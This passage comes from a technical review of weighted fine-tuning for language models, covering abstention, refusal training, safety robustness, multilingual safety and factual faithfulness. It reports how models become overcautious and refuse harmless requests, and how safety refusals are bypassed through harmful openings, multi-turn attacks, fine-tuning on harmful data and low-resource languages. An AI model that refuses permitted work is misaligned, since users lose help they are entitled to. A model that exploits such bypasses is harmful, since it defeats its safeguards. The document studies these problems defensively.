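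The model had mixed results on questions with no answer. It flagged 67% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 50% of those about real ones. On SelfAware, it flagged only 16% of unanswerable questions, compared with 42% of answerable ones. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), SelfAware's unanswerable questions include matters of opinion, philosophy and the future, whereas the IDK examples trained the model to flag facts it could not recall. Many of the flags on answerable questions were also justified, since the model got only 31% of those questions right.

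### Whether the weighting improved self-knowledge

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* credits its weighting with a better distinction between known and unknown questions. To test the weighting, it compared three versions that used the same labels: knowledge weighting, equal weights, and a reversed rule that gives unfamiliar questions the most weight. For Qwen2.5-3B, the published accuracy, precision and false-alarm rates give these results:

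| Dataset | Answers flagged | Knowledge weighting | Equal weights | Reversed weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Correct | 7% | 16% | 17% |
| | Wrong | 40% | 64% | 71% |
| MedQA | Correct | 25% | 42% | 48% |
| | Wrong | 55% | 71% | 79% |
| SciQ | Correct | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| | Wrong | 27% | 41% | 44% |

More weight on the IDK examples made the model flag more of its answers, both right and wrong, as the tilt formula predicts. A statistic called d′ can separate this shift from a change in how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves assumed to describe the model's doubt, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Averaged over the three datasets, d′ was about 1.1 with knowledge weighting and 1.2 with the other two rules. Knowledge weighting made the model less likely to flag answers but no better at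 choosing which ones to flag.

A developer may still want that if needless doubts are a serious problem. Better labels may have improved discrimination more. On Llama, average d′ was about 0.9 for R-Tuning and 1.1 for knowledge weighting, which used more careful labels as well as different weights. The choice of judge also changed the labels. Exact word matching marked 40% of SciQ questions as completely unknown, compared with 14% for the judge model. With the exact-match labels, the trained Llama model flagged 19% of its correct SciQ answers, up from 4%.

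### A special token or an ordinary sentence

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, introduced a dedicated IDK token with a different kind of training. They continued pretraining on ordinary text and changed the target whenever the model's most likely next token was wrong. The share of the target that moved to the IDK token was

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

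where p_correct is the model's probability for the correct token and p_max is its highest probability for any token. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "Germany" 0.6 and "France" 0.1. The new target is then 0.58 on "France" and 0.42 on the IDK token. If the model's top choice is right, the target stays the same and the loss penalises any probability on the IDK token. Without these safeguards, the model learned to predict the IDK token almost everywhere.

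This loss needs no labelled questions. It changes the training target, so its results are related evidence but don't directly test token weights. With Mistral-7B, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 48% of questions to about 20%, while correct answers stayed at 52%. On PopQA, a set of questions about individual entities, wrong answers fell from about 65% to 6%, but correct answers also fell, from 36% to 21%.

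A special token that means "I don't know" is easier to weight than a sentence, because there is no template wording to upweight along with it. It is also easier to threshold, because a developer can read its probability at a chosen position and set a cut-off. This is harder with a sentence, which can begin in many ways. R-Tuning avoids the problem by supplying the words "I am" and comparing the probabilities of "sure" and "unsure".

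A special token also makes expressions of doubt easier to count, because the developer doesn't need a list of phrases to search for. Yang and colleagues searched for six, including "I apologize" and "not familiar with", so their test would have missed "I have no idea". If the token comes after an answer, the developer can check directly whether the doubt was justified.

A new token for "I don't know" has no meaning until training gives it one. In the two smallest models that Cohen and colleagues tested, the token's initial probability was so low that the computer rounded it to zero, and training failed. A model can also predict the token when the wording is uncertain but the fact is not, since ordinary text often has several good continuations. Cohen and colleagues ignored the token when they tested summarisation because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long text. They suggest applying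 this training only to tokens such as names.

A model that says it does not know in a full sentence uses words it already understands and can explain the problem. When one of Yang and colleagues' trained models declined to answer whether Thomas Edison feared the dark, it added that there was no record of this. But training may mainly teach the wording. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes SFT on refusals as the stage that teaches the standard format, and relies on later preference training to improve the model's decisions about when to refuse.

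Llama also expressed doubt more often when the IDK token came before the answer rather than after it. It flagged 27% of its correct HaluEval answers instead of 11%, and 77% of its wrong ones instead of 56%. But d′ was about the same for both positions on all three training datasets, so position seems to have mainly affected how often the model expressed doubt. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* suggests instead that a later token allows a better-informed judgement.

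### When the labels go out of date

An "I don't know" label is based on which questions the model could answer before training. If the model becomes able to answer the question during training, the example still trains it to say it does not know. Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict and consider it a major cause of over-refusal.

To test how much training changes what a model can answer, researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B on questions it already answered well, then tested it again on the others. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, up to 69% of the questions that started below 50% correctness improved. This figure overstates the problem because it counts any rise, however small, in the probability of the right option, and random changes alone would raise that probability for about half of the questions. On TriviaQA, where improvement required more correct answers among ten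 samples, only 12–23% improved.

R-Tuning provides stronger evidence. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on short factual questions, replacing the answers to those labelled unknown with refusals. The original model got 38% of similar test questions right. Ordinary SFT raised that to 64%, but the model trained on refusals answered only 38% correctly and declined most of the rest. The labels had therefore marked as unknown many questions that the model could have answered after ordinary training. Removing the reference answers probably caused much of this loss, since the model could no longer learn from them.

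Zhu and colleagues' reply is to re-estimate the labels. After the trial training run, they drop any unknown question on which the model has improved, then train the original model on what remains. Their full method, CRaFT, also uses how consistent the model's answers are to choose examples. The results for LLaMA-3-8B, as right and wrong answers in percent, were:

| Training | MMLU: right / wrong | TriviaQA: right / wrong |
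|---|---|---|
| None | 67 / 33 | 67 / 33 |
| Ordinary SFT, no refusals | 70 / 31 | 55 / 38 |
| Refusals with the original labels | 64 / 22 | 45 / 13 |
| Refusals with re-estimated labels | 62 / 18 | 43 / 11 |
| CRaFT | 53 / 10 | 44 / 11 |

Re-estimation slightly reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced correct ones, so it did not solve over-refusal. It raised the Truthful Helpfulness Score by 4.6 points on MMLU and 1.7 on TriviaQA. Ordinary SFT on data without refusals also produced more than half of the drop in correct answers on TriviaQA.

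The mix of examples may matter more than outdated labels here. Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every ordinary answer, although the original model got two thirds of TriviaQA questions right. For questions the model cannot tell apart, this is roughly equivalent to weighting refusals by 8. Re-estimation changed which questions had refusals as targets but kept the same ratio.

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning can also produce outdated labels, because it trains the model on an answer and then on an IDK token that marks the answer as unknown. The low weight on these examples limits the effect. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* suggests applying ordinary SFT first and knowledge weighting afterwards. If the developer measured the knowledge scores between the two stages, the labels would reflect what the first stage had taught. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead bases its labels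 on the model's internal beliefs and aims to reduce both over-refusal and invented answers.

Later training can also weaken the habit. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning for reasoning makes models worse at declining questions they should not answer. A developer who adds this fine-tuning would need to measure wrong answers and needless refusals again.

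## Weighting refusals and other safety-critical tokens

Developers must test what a model knows before training it to say "I don't know", but not before training it to refuse harmful requests. The first few words of a response largely determine whether it is a refusal, so changing the weights on those few tokens could have a large effect, including on how the model responds to harmless requests.

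### Safety training and the first few tokens

In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. On harmful answers, chat models' predictions differed from their base models' far more at the start than later on. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of those requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reliance on the opening is also a weakness, because once a harmful answer is past its first few tokens, attempts to make the model continue it often succeed.

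Qi and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the training examples. People seldom write an answer that starts harmful and then becomes a refusal, so ordinary SFT data contains no refusal tokens at those later positions, and upweighting refusal tokens has no effect there. They added such examples, which made models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead ordered training into stages and suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. The model may not need to learn to recognise harm at those depths, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's internal state still reflects the harm there.

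### Upweighting refusal tokens in W-DOOR

The clearest direct test of extra weight on refusals comes from Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. Their unweighted method, DOOR, trains the model with SFT on refusals, including refusals that follow a harmful opening. It also has a loss term that makes harmful answers less likely, and a third that preserves ordinary abilities by training on general instructions. W-DOOR keeps all of this and gives each refusal token a weight:

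$$w_t = \left(\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here p_safe is the token's probability under a model already trained to prefer safe answers, p_ref is its probability under a reference model given the same preceding text, and τ is 5. Because the weight is the fifth root of the ratio p_safe/p_ref, it stays mild even where the two probabilities differ greatly. If the safer model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.64 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the ratio is 32 and the weight is 2. A ratio of 1/32 would give a weight of 0.5.

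The rule finds tokens that safety training has made more likely, so nobody has to mark the spans by hand. Zhao and colleagues found that, with some noise, the rule emphasised words such as "cannot" in responses that begin harmfully and then refuse. When the refusal came straight after the request, the rule mostly emphasised words that had little to do with the refusal.

They trained two models on 400 harmful requests and 400 general instructions. In the table, attack success is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer, and HellaSwag is a test of common-sense reasoning:

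| Model | Measure | Before training | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Attack success after a harmful opening | 0.547 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| | Attack success over several turns | 0.521 | 0.489 | 0.447 |
| | HellaSwag accuracy | 0.577 | 0.565 | 0.573 |
| | XSTest refusal rate | 0.409 | 0.407 | 0.440 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Attack success after a harmful opening | 0.346 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| | Attack success over several turns | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.347 |
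| | HellaSwag accuracy | 0.536 | 0.504 | 0.507 |
| | XSTest refusal rate | 0.422 | 0.407 | 0.440 |

DOOR, the unweighted method, stopped 90% of the successful attacks on Llama that used harmful openings, and adding weights stopped more than a third of the rest. On Gemma, almost none of these attacks still succeeded with DOOR, but weighting lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 18 points, compared with 4 on Llama. Weighting changed the success rate of two other kinds of attack by less than a point, and it did not lower either model's HellaSwag accuracy compared with DOOR.

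The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of token choice, because W-DOOR doesn't rescale its weights to average 1 and so may also change how much the refusals count against the other two loss terms. Testing DOOR with a uniformly larger or smaller refusal term would separate the two effects. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes largely from giving less weight to unimportant words. Some of those words also appear in harmful answers, so one of DOOR's loss terms raises their probability while another lowers it.

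### Whether W-DOOR increased over-refusal

Zhao and colleagues consider the rise from 0.407 to 0.440 on XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, a side effect of the weights. They created the openings used in training by cutting harmful answers off at a random point. Some of those openings contained nothing harmful yet, so the model may have learned to switch to a refusal after harmless words. Extra weight on the words that make the switch would strengthen that mistake. The tilt formula gives another reason to expect more refusals wherever the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

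The measurements are too unreliable to confirm either explanation. The published table gives the same pair of XSTest rates for Llama and Gemma, although the two models' rates differ before fine-tuning and with the other training methods. That looks like a copying error, so the Gemma figures shouldn't count as an independent result.

Some of the refusal rates are also impossible with the 350 safe queries that Zhao and colleagues describe. A rate of 0.396, for example, falls between 138 and 139 refusals out of 350. Every rate in the table fits a whole number of refusals out of 450, which is the total number of prompts in XSTest. Of these, 250 are harmless and 200 are harmful prompts included for contrast, so a model that refused all the harmful prompts and no others would have a refusal rate of 0.444.

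If the test did use all 450 prompts, W-DOOR refused 15 more prompts than DOOR, and some or all of those refusals could have been correct. The experiment is good evidence that modest weights can make refusals more robust, but it doesn't establish whether the weights cause over-refusal.

W-DOOR's XSTest refusal rate and its attack success on Gemma both fell over ten passes through the data. A model that was only becoming more willing to refuse would not show this pattern. The model may have been learning to tell harmful from harmless requests, although the uncertainty about the prompts applies here too.

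### The stock statement and the reason

A typical refusal has a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, examined which part makes models refuse harmless requests. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 refusals, changing only the form of the refusals. They then tested the models on harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?", and counted an answer as compliant only if it was helpful.

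These are the shares of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. XSTest and OKTest contain only harmless prompts here, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful ones:

| Form of the refusals in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Statement alone | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reason alone | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
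| Reason alone, generic | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reason alone, request-specific | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Statement in the middle of the reason | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Statement after the reason | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Statement in 15 phrasings, then reason | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Removing the statement raised compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. Naming the requested action in the reason, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal" rather than "This kind of behavior is illegal", raised compliance to 80%.

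Safety probably declined slightly. Llama's compliance with harmful MaliciousInstruct requests rose from 2% to 6% with the reason alone. Mistral's rose from 0% to 6% with the reason alone and to 8% with request-specific reasons. When GPT-5.1 judged the same kind of test, the rates with the reason alone were 2% for Llama and 0% for Mistral, so part of the increase depends on the judge. On four benchmarks that include adversarially worded requests, Llama's average harmful compliance was 20% with the reason alone, 21% with both parts and 25% with the statement alone.

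The main result held for all four models. Mistral's compliance on XSTest was 75% when trained on the reason alone and 49% when trained on both parts. The corresponding figures were 68% and 44% for Gemma, and 65% and 37% for Qwen. The result also held when Kim and Kim used up to 2,048 refusals or models with about 70 billion parameters. Length doesn't explain the difference, since reasons cut to one sentence, about as long as the stock statement, still produced much less over-refusal.

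Scores on general benchmarks changed little on average, and Kim and Kim consider the overall differences negligible. Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics varied more, from 69% with the reason alone to 76% with both parts and 82% with the statement alone.

### Why a fixed opening spreads to harmless requests

Moving the statement to the end of the refusal, with almost the same wording, raised Llama's XSTest compliance by 21 points, while deleting it raised compliance by 32 points. About two thirds of the benefit for Llama therefore came from changing how the refusal begins. Qwen gained 24 points when the statement was moved and 28 when it was deleted.

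If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", the model can learn to open that way for anything that resembles a harmful request. The first words vary with the user's request when refusals begin with their reasons instead. Kim and Kim's other experiments fit this account. Using fifteen phrasings of the refusal statement caused less over-refusal than using one, presumably because this spread the probability over several openings. The neutral phrase "Thank you for asking!" caused nearly as much over-refusal as the stock statement, although it doesn't refuse anything. It probably signaled during training that a refusal would follow.

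Kim and Kim also examined which words in a harmless XSTest prompt most affected the model's uncertainty about its first token. When Llama was trained with both parts, a risky-sounding word had the most influence in 48 of 79 prompts, and a word that carried the real meaning did in 7. When it was trained with the reason alone, a word that carried the real meaning had the most influence in 78 of the 79. This is evidence that the models differed in what they had learned, not only in how they worded refusals.

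Their keyword experiment is less clear-cut. They added the stock statement only to refusals of requests containing one chosen word, such as "money", and tested harmless prompts containing the same word. Compliance on harmless "money" prompts fell from 60% to 36% when the chosen word was "money", but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was "kill", "drug", "steal" or "shoot". Only 6 points of the drop, or three prompts out of 50, are therefore specific to "money". The effect was more specific for "shoot". Compliance on harmless "shoot" prompts fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was the chosen word and stayed between 88% and 90% when another word was chosen.

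Part of the effect occurs without training. When Kim and Kim put two example refusals in the prompt of the untrained Llama model, it complied with 81% of harmless XSTest prompts if the examples gave only reasons, and 52% if they also had the stock statement. Models evidently imitate the format of refusals in the prompt, so some of the over-refusal after SFT may be similar imitation.

The choice between the two parts also matters for honesty, because a refusal that gives only its reason avoids the false claim of inability in "I'm unable to assist". However, the tests measured compliance, not whether the stated reason was the model's real one, and a model can learn to recite the law on counterfeiting just as it learns to apologise.

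### Deleting a statement and masking it

Kim and Kim removed the statement from the training examples, which is different from giving it a weight of 0. Take the refusal "I can't help with that. Counterfeiting money is illegal." The three treatments train the model on different things:

| Treatment | Context before the reason | First token the loss covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | Request and statement | "I" |
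| Statement masked | Request and statement | "Counterfeiting", after the statement |
| Statement deleted | Request only | "Counterfeiting", straight after the request |

Deleting the statement trains the model to open its answer with the reason, whereas masking it trains the model to give the reason once the statement is there. With masking, nothing in the refusals trains the model to begin its answer with either part. A base model given a harmful request would therefore begin the way the general instruction examples taught it to, usually by answering. Masking could thus reduce over-refusal by making the model refuse less often overall, including when requests are harmful.

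A low weight, such as 0.2, would fall between ordinary SFT and masking. The tilt formula implies that it would produce fewer refusals in cases the model can't tell apart, but the remaining refusals would keep the same stock opening. Kim and Kim's results therefore don't identify a good weight for the statement, but they suggest that raising the weight on a fixed opening is unwise. A developer who wants refusals to count for more would probably do better to put the extra weight on the words that name the requested action, though this needs a direct test.

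### Harmless examples close to the harmful ones

Over-refusal can arise without a stock statement or extra weight on tokens. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless phrases, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". When SFT trains a model to refuse the request, the model learns to associate both these phrases and the harmful part with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such phrases refusal triggers.

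GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests to keep only their harmless content, and the rewrites were given to a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been largely removed. The model refused 4% of them before safety training and all of them after SFT on refusals alone. When the training also included harmless examples, with a loss coefficient four times that of the refusals, it still refused 71%. It refused rewrites less often when they were less similar to the original requests, and refused 45% of the least similar ones.

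Changing the harmless examples helped more. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from a public dataset, Alpaca, with 248 examples built from the refusal triggers themselves:

| Test of the trained Llama 3 model | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refusals, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
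| Refusals, difficult harmless prompts (OR-Bench) | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Attack success (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples show the model what distinguishes a harmless request from a harmful one with the same wording. Giving more weight to either kind of request cannot do this. Some of the improvement may still come from a general shift towards answering, because attack success rose as refusals fell. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have missed any that were worded differently.

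### Weights that protect an existing refusal

W-DOOR uses weights to help teach a model to refuse. Other methods use weights to preserve refusals that a model already makes, which later fine-tuning can quickly erase. Qi and colleagues found that six training steps on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. They proposed limiting how much fine-tuning can change those tokens' probabilities.

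Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, choose tokens by identity instead of position. Their method, PACT, scores every token in the vocabulary by how much more probability, on average, a safety-trained model gives it than the base model does when answering harmful questions. The 50 highest-scoring tokens become the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten included "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and a comma.

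To test whether these tokens mattered, the researchers added 5 to their logits in the base model, which multiplies a single token's odds by about 148. Attack success fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same change to random tokens had little effect. Blocking the safety tokens raised attack success only to 41.5%. A model made much more likely to say "I" and "cannot" will refuse more, and this experiment used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the tokens help the model refuse only when it should.

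PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss. It uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in S} r_t(v)\log\frac{r_t(v)}{q_t(v)}, \qquad r_t(v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p_{\text{ref}}(u)\,d(u)}$$

S is the set of safety tokens, q_t is the fine-tuned model's distribution over that set, and p_ref comes from a frozen copy of the safety-trained model. The main experiments set λ to 3. Unlike a token weight, the penalty can push against the training example. If a harmful example continues with "Sure" where the reference model would have written "I", ordinary SFT pushes towards "Sure" at any positive weight, while the penalty pushes towards the reference model's choice among the safety tokens.

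The scores also shift PACT's target away from the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gives "cannot" and "can" equal probability among the safety tokens, and "cannot" has three times the score, the penalty is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives "cannot" 75% and "can" 25%. This is the tilt formula applied to the reference model's probabilities.

The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful. Each cell gives task accuracy and then attack success on HarmBench, in percent:

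| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | Limit on the first tokens | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 56.6 / 7.0 | 81.7 / 94.5 | 56.0 / 80.0 | 80.9 / 29.5 |
| Movie-review sentiment | 87.2 / 7.0 | 95.9 / 95.0 | 92.3 / 45.5 | 92.8 / 20.5 |
| News topics | 83.2 / 7.0 | 89.9 / 95.0 | 89.3 / 45.5 | 89.1 / 13.5 |

PACT kept most of the refusals and nearly all of the improvement in mathematics, while the limit on the first tokens prevented the model from learning the mathematics. On Llama-3.1-8B, PACT reduced attack success after mathematics training from 87.0% to zero. The advantage was much smaller when the news examples contained nothing harmful. Attack success was then 6.0% with PACT and 8.0% with ordinary SFT, and PACT lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

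Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time on the news task, which shows how much the weights contributed:

| Version of the penalty | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Safety tokens only | 69.0% |
| Safety tokens, weighted by score | 51.5% |
| Adding reference predictions made without the user's request | 10.5% |
| Letting that addition fade later in the answer | 13.5% |

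Choosing the 50 tokens removed 4 points, weighting them removed 17.5, and improving the reference removed 41. The reference is a frozen model that supplies the training target. In a harmful training example, its context includes the harmful text, which makes it less likely to refuse. Hiding the user's request partly reverses this. Even a well-chosen weight does little good if the reference has become less likely to refuse.

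The main experiments measured attack success and task accuracy but not refusals of harmless prompts. This gap matters because the scores favour words typical of refusals at every position, so low attack success could come partly from the model refusing more readily in general.

### Carrying refusals into other languages

Many models refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in languages with less training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as its own teacher to narrow this gap. The teacher is a frozen copy that receives the request in both English and the target language, with an instruction to reason in English. The student receives the request only in the target language and learns to match the teacher's predictions at each token.

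The method then weights each position by two quantities:

$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\left(1 - p_S(y_t^*)\right)$$

H_t is the entropy over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, y*_t is the teacher's most likely token, and p_S is the student's probability for y*_t. The weight is high where the teacher is confident and the student gives y*_t a low probability. If the first factor is 0.9, a student probability of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.81, and a student probability of 0.9 gives 0.09. DFT would instead give more weight to a token that the student already rates as likely. The method then rescales the weights in each answer to average 1, so they don't change the overall size of the loss, whereas W-DOOR's weights may.

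Qin and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests in ten languages, four of which appeared in training. The next table gives average attack success on the MultiJail benchmark when the student learned from its own answers:

| Model | Before training | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
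| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The weights helped in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models, two benchmarks and two ways of generating the training answers. But they account for only 3% to 13% of the total reduction in the table, and the rest came from the teacher. Not all weighting rules help. On Qwen3-8B, two other adaptive rules gave attack success of 10.9% and 12.2%, and the second is worse than no weighting.

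The Qwen3 figures also overstate the remaining danger, because Qin and colleagues counted meaningless answers as failures. In Swahili, 61% of the trained model's answers were meaningless and only 7% were unsafe. The training also preserved general abilities, as measured by a multilingual knowledge test. Llama-3-8B scored 48.2% before and after training, while ordinary SFT on safe answers reduced its score to 17.7%.

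To check where the weights fell, the researchers had GPT-4o label the spans that carried a safety judgment or refusal. On Llama-3-8B, the average weight before rescaling was 0.18 in those spans and 0.12 elsewhere. The rule therefore gives safety-critical tokens only moderately more weight, and the model still learns from the rest of the answer.

These weights should also be less likely to cause over-refusal than extra weight on example refusals. W-DOOR's weight depends on which token the example contains, so it can shift the balance between refusing and answering. These weights apply to the teacher's whole distribution at a position, so they don't change what the student is meant to learn there. If the student refuses harmless requests, the cause is more likely to be the teacher than the weights.

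## Weighting factual details and citations

Factual details and citations are scattered throughout an answer, whereas a refusal usually depends on a few words at the start. One date or source number can be wrong while everything around it is right. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions and found that unsupported details made up 2.8% of the tokens on average. Giving such short spans extra weight is an obvious thing to try.

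### Extra weight on names and dates

In an early attempt, *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 questions, each with an answer and a supporting fact from Wikipedia. The model learned to answer each question with and without the fact, and to recall the fact from the question alone.

The extra weight applied only to recalling the fact. An entity recogniser marked names, dates and similar details, because earlier studies had found that models invent these most often. A second rule added the 30 most central tokens in the model's attention pattern. Tokens selected by either method had a weight of 1.1, and the rest had a weight of 1.

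A weight of 1.1 is a very small increase. If names and dates make up 30% of the tokens in a fact, it raises their share of the weight to 32%. Where half the examples continue with a name, the tilt formula puts the new probability of a name at 52%.

The whole method, including the two added tasks, had these results. TruthX is a separate method that edits the model's internal states:

| Model | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | TruthfulQA, best answer ranked first | TruthfulQA, probability on true answers |
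|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.2% | 58.7% | 24.6% | 37.8% |
| With Faithful Finetuning | 74.9% | 61.1% | 24.5% | 38.6% |
| With TruthX | 63.7% | 62.3% | 50.7% | 70.9% |
| With both | 65.4% | 63.7% | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Faithful Finetuning improved both FACTOR scores by more than two points but, when used on its own, hardly changed TruthfulQA scores. Both tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten texts, so neither measures how often the model invents a date when it generates text.

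The ablation is weak evidence that the entity weights help. With TruthX applied, adding the weights raised the share of TruthfulQA questions with the best answer ranked first from 51.8% to 52.3%, or four more questions out of 817. That comparison used the checkpoint with the highest score on this measure. At the checkpoint with the most probability on true answers, the weighted model got 13 fewer questions right than the unweighted one. Differences this small and inconsistent could easily be noise, although Hu and colleagues interpret the ablation as support for entity weighting.

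They also tested whether the chosen spans were especially informative about errors. The model's average uncertainty over a whole fact correlated at 0.209 with whether it preferred a false answer. Giving the chosen spans more weight in that average raised the correlation to 0.213, a negligible difference with only 300 questions.

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with larger weights, and research has mostly moved to methods that also use wrong tokens. Positive weights are still in use, though. *POTracker* (2026), a system for writing power outage reports, assigns a weight to each item in the vocabulary and rescales the weights to average 1. This is simple to implement, but it gives the "3" in a date the same weight as the "3" in a citation.

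### What a correct date teaches

Suppose a training answer contains "The bridge opened in 1932", with a weight of 10 on "1932". Training makes "1932" more likely after "The bridge opened in" and every other year less likely. The example doesn't teach the model to leave out the date when it summarises an article that gives no opening date for a different bridge. If the model didn't already know when the first bridge opened, the example may even have taught it to write a specific year when it has no information.

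Extra weight on names can also make a model more specific than it should be. After "according to", some example answers have a person's name and others have "officials". If the model can't tell the cases apart, the opening-token effect makes it name someone more often, and some of those extra names will be wrong.

There is better evidence for using positive weights to ignore bad examples. Cha and Lee (2024), in *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts*, found that pretrained models tend to be less certain about text that its source doesn't support. They used that uncertainty to weight the loss on training examples. An automatic faithfulness score rose from 0.69 to 0.80 on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations based on supplied passages, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 on medical questions. Like any non-negative weighting,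 this method can't push the model away from unsupported claims.

### Training on the wrong words

In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) use wrong words as negative examples. Four models generated roughly 112,000 summaries of news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked any spans that contradicted or went beyond the source. The baseline was SFT on the summaries with no marked spans.

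Marking errors differs from marking names, as one of the conversations shows. Robert agrees to collect balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. In the baseline model's summary, Robert is "providing the address". Every name in the sentence is right, so a rule that upweights names would miss the error.

The simplest way to use a marked token is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of its loss. Unlikelihood training instead uses the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the wrong token's probability. Both push the wrong token's logit down, but by very different amounts:

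| Probability of the wrong token | Push down, gradient ascent | Push down, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent makes its largest updates on wrong tokens that the model already rarely predicts, so the updates don't shrink as those tokens become less likely. Unlikelihood training instead focuses on wrong tokens with high probability, and its updates shrink as that probability falls. This difference probably explains why gradient ascent worked only when the wrong tokens had about 1% of the weight, and why larger weights could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped when wrong tokens had 70% of the weight.

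A third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's parameter changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's. The table gives scores on the chat conversations, first from GPT-4o on a five-point scale and then from AlignScore, a separate consistency checker:

| Model | SFT on faithful summaries | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
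|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.04 / 0.868 | 4.09 / 0.873 | 4.17 / 0.896 | 4.01 / 0.878 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4.17 / 0.871 | 4.18 / 0.876 | 4.34 / 0.896 | 4.23 / 0.890 |
| OLMo2-7B | 4.53 / 0.902 | 4.55 / 0.906 | 4.68 / 0.917 | 4.73 / 0.918 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.58 / 0.900 | 4.64 / 0.918 | 4.75 / 0.918 | 4.76 / 0.928 |

Unlikelihood training improved both scores for every model. GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the first score, so some of the improvement in that score may reflect GPT-4o's biases. Huang, Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not properly tested the labels. The gains in AlignScore are better evidence because GPT-4o did not supply that score.

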